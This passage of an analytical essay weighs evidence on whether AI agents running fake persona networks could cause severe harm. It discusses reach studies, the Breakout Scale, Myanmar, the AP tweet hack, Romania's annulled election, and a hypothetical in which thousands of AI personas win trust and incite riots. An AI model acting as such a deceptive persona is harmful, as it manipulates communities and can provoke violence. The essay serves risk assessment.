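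However, engagement is an imperfect guide to audience size. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels praising China, drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. Some of the viewers may have been fake too, but plenty of real people watch videos without commenting. CopyCop's posts also got minimal engagement, yet the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference said the operation had very high visibility.

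Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume, so more content need not find more readers. Someone who wants false stories about vaccines can already find more than she could ever read, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and rarely see such stories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who predicted that Meta's open-weight LLaMA model would not cause a wave of misinformation, argue that AI reduces the cost of writing a false story but not the cost of distributing it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply the demand argument to elections, where a new message has to compete with entertainment as well as with every other campaign. They allow that AI content could matter more where people have little other information.

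These arguments are strongest against an AI that only writes. An agent that runs accounts can also distribute some of what it writes, since it can join the harbor residents' discussions without buying an advertisement. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots posing as people might befriend users and then misinform them, but called the idea "entirely speculative at the moment". By 2026 Anthropic had found an operator using Claude to impersonate a real activist in conversations with the activist's contacts. Simon and Altay included relationships with AI among the fears they considered exaggerated in 2025, but the skeptics' main evidence on persuasion comes from advertising and other mass messages.

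Graphika's cases may also leave out networks that hide well. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports almost the opposite of what Graphika found. The company trained machine learning models to identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, and concluded that the accounts were behaving more like humans instead of flooding the platform. Nobody had publicly attributed these accounts to an operator, so the conclusion depends on the models having identified the right ones.

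Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as advanced as the one GoLaxy described in its leaked files. The Regulatory Review reports that GoLaxy's system had targeted 117 members of the US Congress, but that doesn't show that any of them read a post.

### Who saw the deceptive networks of 2020

The best data on reach come from Meta, which records when a post appears on someone's screen. Most earlier researchers had to infer exposure from who followed or mentioned an account. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records to count how many American adults saw posts from 49 deceptive networks on Facebook and Instagram between June 2020 and February 2021. Thirteen of the networks had a strategic goal, such as influencing public debate. The other 36 were run for money and used American politics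 to attract clicks.

Together the networks ran 4,101 Facebook accounts and reached 37 million people there, or 15 percent of adult users, plus 3 million on Instagram. But the average Facebook viewer saw fewer than five of their posts in almost eight months, and Facebook counts a view after only a quarter of a second. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed.

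Reach was also uneven. Three networks accounted for over 70 percent of the people reached, while eight of the 49 reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. The most successful was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users directly and 13 million through people outside the network who reshared its posts. Across all the networks, fewer than 6 percent of the Facebook users who saw the posts reshared any, but those reshares brought in most of the audience.

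Another of the top three was a group in Kosovo with six fake accounts and a comedy page that it had taken over. An autonomy threshold based on the number of accounts a model can manage would rate this operation as trivial, yet it reached far more people than networks with hundreds of accounts. The comedy page already had followers, which a new persona lacks.

The unevenness might still favor automation if luck largely decides which networks' posts strangers share, because an operator who can run fifty campaigns for the price of one is more likely to have one spread widely. Running more campaigns would add little if success depends on money or an existing audience. Rally Forge spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertising, which suggests that money helped. Appel and colleagues could not establish why outsiders shared some networks' posts and ignored others, so their data fit either explanation.

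The study also did not count comments, an important omission for persona networks. Rally Forge used comments heavily, and data of this kind would miss the harbor consultant's twenty replies on the town forum. Meta identified the networks and the accounts belonging to them, and the outside researchers could not check whether its list was complete.

### From exposure to changed minds

Swed and Giemza, researchers at Texas Tech University, describe hundreds of workers at Russia's Internet Research Agency running fake accounts from a building in St. Petersburg in 2016. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the agency's posts. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) explains why that number is a poor measure of impact. It doesn't show how often each person saw the posts or how large the targeted groups were, and it leaves out other platforms and anyone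 who heard the messages offline.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues, the most direct test of the Twitter campaign. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during 2016 and compared changes in their answers with how many posts from the Russian accounts had probably appeared in their feeds. Most of the exposure went to strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote against Hillary Clinton. The sample was too small to detect a very slight effect, and the study covered only Twitter.

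Appel and colleagues looked for effects in 2020 with a much larger survey of 72,962 people, but only two networks, both run for profit, had reached enough of them to analyze. People who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true news from false. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, ideology and earlier media habits largely removed that difference. The networks may have reached people who were already misinformed, but Appel and colleagues warn against concluding this, because differences they hadn't measured could easily have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

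Controlled experiments with political advertising provide firmer evidence. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact had no effect on average on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and changed turnout only slightly. That result is the best evidence against the idea that influence builds up through repetition. Laboratory studies do find that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but Simon and Altay note that the effect disappears when people don't trust the source.

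The comparison with advertising is also weak on trust. Voters know that a campaign paid for an advertisement, and they discount it accordingly. The harbor residents don't know that anybody paid for the retired ferry captain, and after two months of football talk some of them may like him. A persona network is meant to supply the trusted source that the advertisements lacked. Simon and Altay would probably answer that people favor their own beliefs over what others tell them, as research on social learning has found. Neither side has a field study of invented neighbors who stay in a community for months.

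Schroeder and colleagues blame the limits of human labor for the weak results of 2016, but the Russian agency had enough workers to post in volume. Nimmo reports that it published over nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, more of them in Russian than in English. Its workers had too little time to hold long, personal conversations from thousands of accounts. A capable AI agent could hold those conversations, and if AI makes the next such agency more effective, that will probably be the reason, rather than a higher volume of posts.

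The 2024 elections were an early test of AI in politics, but not of autonomous networks. Up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Meta also judged the impact modest. These findings are strong evidence against the predictions people made about deepfakes, but operators did not yet have models that could run accounts for weeks.

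Even a tiny effect can matter in a close vote. If 4,000 people vote in the harbor referendum, a shift of half a percentage point changes 20 votes, which might be enough to change the result. The residents would have good reason to be angry, but nobody would have died, and even a thousand referendums stolen this way would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

### The Breakout Scale and quiet operations

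Investigators can rarely measure changes of opinion while an operation is running, so Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale, which measures how far the operation's messages spread. OpenAI uses the scale in its threat reports. Nimmo updated it in an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), and the examples below come from both versions.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
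|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly unnoticed |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
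| 4 | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* included two tweets from Russian fake accounts in an article about Starbucks |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians | The British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn publicized trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| 6 | A policy response, action in the real world or a credible risk of it, or a call for violence | A mob stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 |

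Nimmo calls this potential impact. An operation needs an audience to succeed, but a large audience doesn't guarantee success. The top category, Category 6, also covers events of very different sizes, so a high rating doesn't establish severe harm. On May 21, 2016, the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic center and one in its defense. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo lists organizing protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place as an example of a credible risk, so the Houston rallies would fall into Category 6 along with the attack on the Capitol.

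The scale gives some support to the view that persistence is dangerous. Nimmo treats a long operation as a series of moments, each with its own category. Secondary Infektion was nearly always a Category 2 operation until the trade documents took it to Category 5 shortly before a general election. Spamouflage, a large pro-Chinese network, usually shared its videos only among its own fake accounts, but Venezuela's foreign minister reposted one of them to 1.7 million followers. An agent that keeps posting at little cost gives its operator more chances of such a moment. It also gives investigators more chances to find the network. Earlier work on Secondary Infektion's failures, for example, helped to expose its success with the trade documents.

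A low rating can be misleading too. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the scale works only for operations that need to go viral. The paper responds to a request from Anthropic, which saw the problem in its 2025 case of a hundred personas for hire. It proposes a framework that also considers conversations between individuals and AI, how well personas integrate into communities, and the information that models contain.

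The harbor campaign's twenty personas on one town forum would be a Category 1 operation even if they decided the vote, because their messages never left the forum. They didn't need to spread further, since creating a false consensus takes only enough apparent neighbors in the place where people look for their neighbors' opinions. But an operation that works quietly can look the same from outside as one that doesn't work. Counting a persona's friendships would show that it had become part of a community, but researchers would still need to find out whether those friends had changed their minds. The ICML paper gives good reason not to treat low ratings as proof that operations are harmless, but that isn't evidence that they cause harm.

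### Three events and the severity bar

Persuasion causes mass harm only if other people act on it, and most political persuasion ends in a vote, an argument or nothing. Swed and Giemza claim that Russian interference helped seed coups in the Sahel region of Africa. A coup can kill people, but it also needs soldiers with their own reasons to seize power. Three better-documented events show different ways manipulation can relate to OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

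Beginning in August 2017, soldiers in Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a covert Facebook campaign that had begun years earlier. They built large followings for pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other entertainment, then used the pages to spread hatred of Muslims. Facebook removed many of the pages and confirmed that the military was behind them.

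The harm in Myanmar was severe, but it is uncertain how much of it the campaign caused. Soldiers did much of the killing under orders, and violence against the Rohingya had broken out before. The UN mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and wanted an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence. The skeptics' evidence also covers countries like Myanmar least. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, whereas for many people in Myanmar Facebook was practically the whole internet.

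In the second event, on April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. American share prices fell at once, and the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

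One false message can therefore cause a very large market loss, and readers who trust the source don't need months of persuasion. But $136 billion is short of "hundreds of billions", and most of it was a paper loss that soon disappeared. The hackers also relied on the credibility of a news agency. Traders would not have reacted the same way to two thousand fake personas posing as neighbors and reporting an explosion, so a model's ability to run personas is nearly irrelevant to this case. The relevant ability is breaking into accounts, which OpenAI already tests under cybersecurity.

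Romania's 2024 presidential election is the hardest case. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been polling in single digits, led the first round on November 24 with about 23 percent of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents then described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, along with undeclared payments to influencers. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won.

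Romanians still disagree about what caused Georgescu's result. The investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him. Another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41 percent in the first round of the new election, so many voters evidently wanted a nationalist candidate. That fits the skeptics' emphasis on demand, although anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote.

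Whatever effect the accounts had on voters, the damage was serious. A court annulled a national election, and the country waited five months for another. The case also weakens the skeptics' argument, because an operation can have this effect without persuading voters if a court believes that it did. An operator who wanted to discredit an election might even hope that investigators would discover the network.

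OpenAI applies its criteria to capabilities, not past events, so the table gives judgments on whether a model that could reproduce each event would qualify. The judgments are independent, and some are debatable.

| Criterion | Myanmar, 2017 | AP tweet, 2013 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible path to severe harm | Yes, as a contribution to violence by an army | Weak, since the loss reversed so quickly | Weak, unless a disputed election leads to deaths or vast losses |
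| Measurable | Partly: tests can cover running the accounts, but not whether readers would support violence | Yes, as a cybersecurity skill | Partly: tests can cover running the accounts, but not the effect on votes |
| Severe | Yes | No | No |
| Net new | No, the military did it with its own staff | No, the hackers needed no AI | Probably not, since ordinary accounts and paid influencers could do most of it |
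| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, death is irreversible | Yes, traders felt the loss immediately | Partly: Romania could vote again, but only after months of disruption |

The Romanian column shows the main weakness of a bar set in deaths and dollars. The annulment of a national election counts for practically nothing, because no estimate of the cost comes near hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could reasonably decide to count it, as the EU Code does by including damage to democratic processes. Romania would then meet the severity criterion, but the case for a threshold would still be incomplete because Romania does not show that frontier AI added anything.

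### What autonomy would have to change

Autonomy matters most for the net-new criterion. A model could meet it by enabling five people to run a campaign like the one that took Myanmar's military as many as 700 people.

But those five people would not have an army. A government that can order soldiers to burn villages can usually also afford 700 propagandists, so automation saves it some money and changes little else. The model would help the five people much more, but only with propaganda. The actors most able to turn persuasion into mass killing are mostly the ones who need AI least. Any new case that met all five criteria would have to be an exception to this pattern, and there are at least two ways it might be.

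One is violence between civilians. *The New York Times* also reported that in September 2017 Myanmar's military intelligence used Facebook to warn Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one. The Houston rallies used a similar tactic and drew about seventy people. A small group with an autonomous network could try it in hundreds of tense places at once, using personas that had belonged to local groups for months. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident, so fifty riots that each killed a hundred people would together reach its threshold of thousands. No documented operation has come close to this without the backing of a state or an armed group.

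The other is financial panic. The AP tweet did no lasting damage because anyone could check that the White House was undamaged. A rumor that depositors are leaving a bank is more dangerous because it can become true if enough of them believe it. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, though that run followed real losses at the bank. A persona network can create the false impression that other depositors are withdrawing their money, and that impression alone gives people a sensible reason to withdraw theirs. To cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, however, the panic would have to bring down several large banks despite deposit insurance and emergency lending.

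Suppose five people without state backing direct a model to run ten thousand personas in a country where two communities already fear each other. Over a year, the personas join local groups, win trust and spread matching rumors on both sides, and thousands of people die in the riots that follow. The harm would be severe and irreversible, and a group that small could not have paid for the work in 2021. Whether the threat is plausible and measurable is harder to establish, because both depend on the same missing evidence. Simulations like Anthropic's can test whether a model could run the accounts, but no ethical experiment can test whether the communities would then attack each other.

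OpenAI accepts a similar gap in biology, where it tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon but not whether the weapon would kill. However, scientists know a good deal about how a pathogen spreads from one person to thousands, and nobody knows as much about how rumors from fake neighbors lead to a massacre, or how often they lead to no violence.
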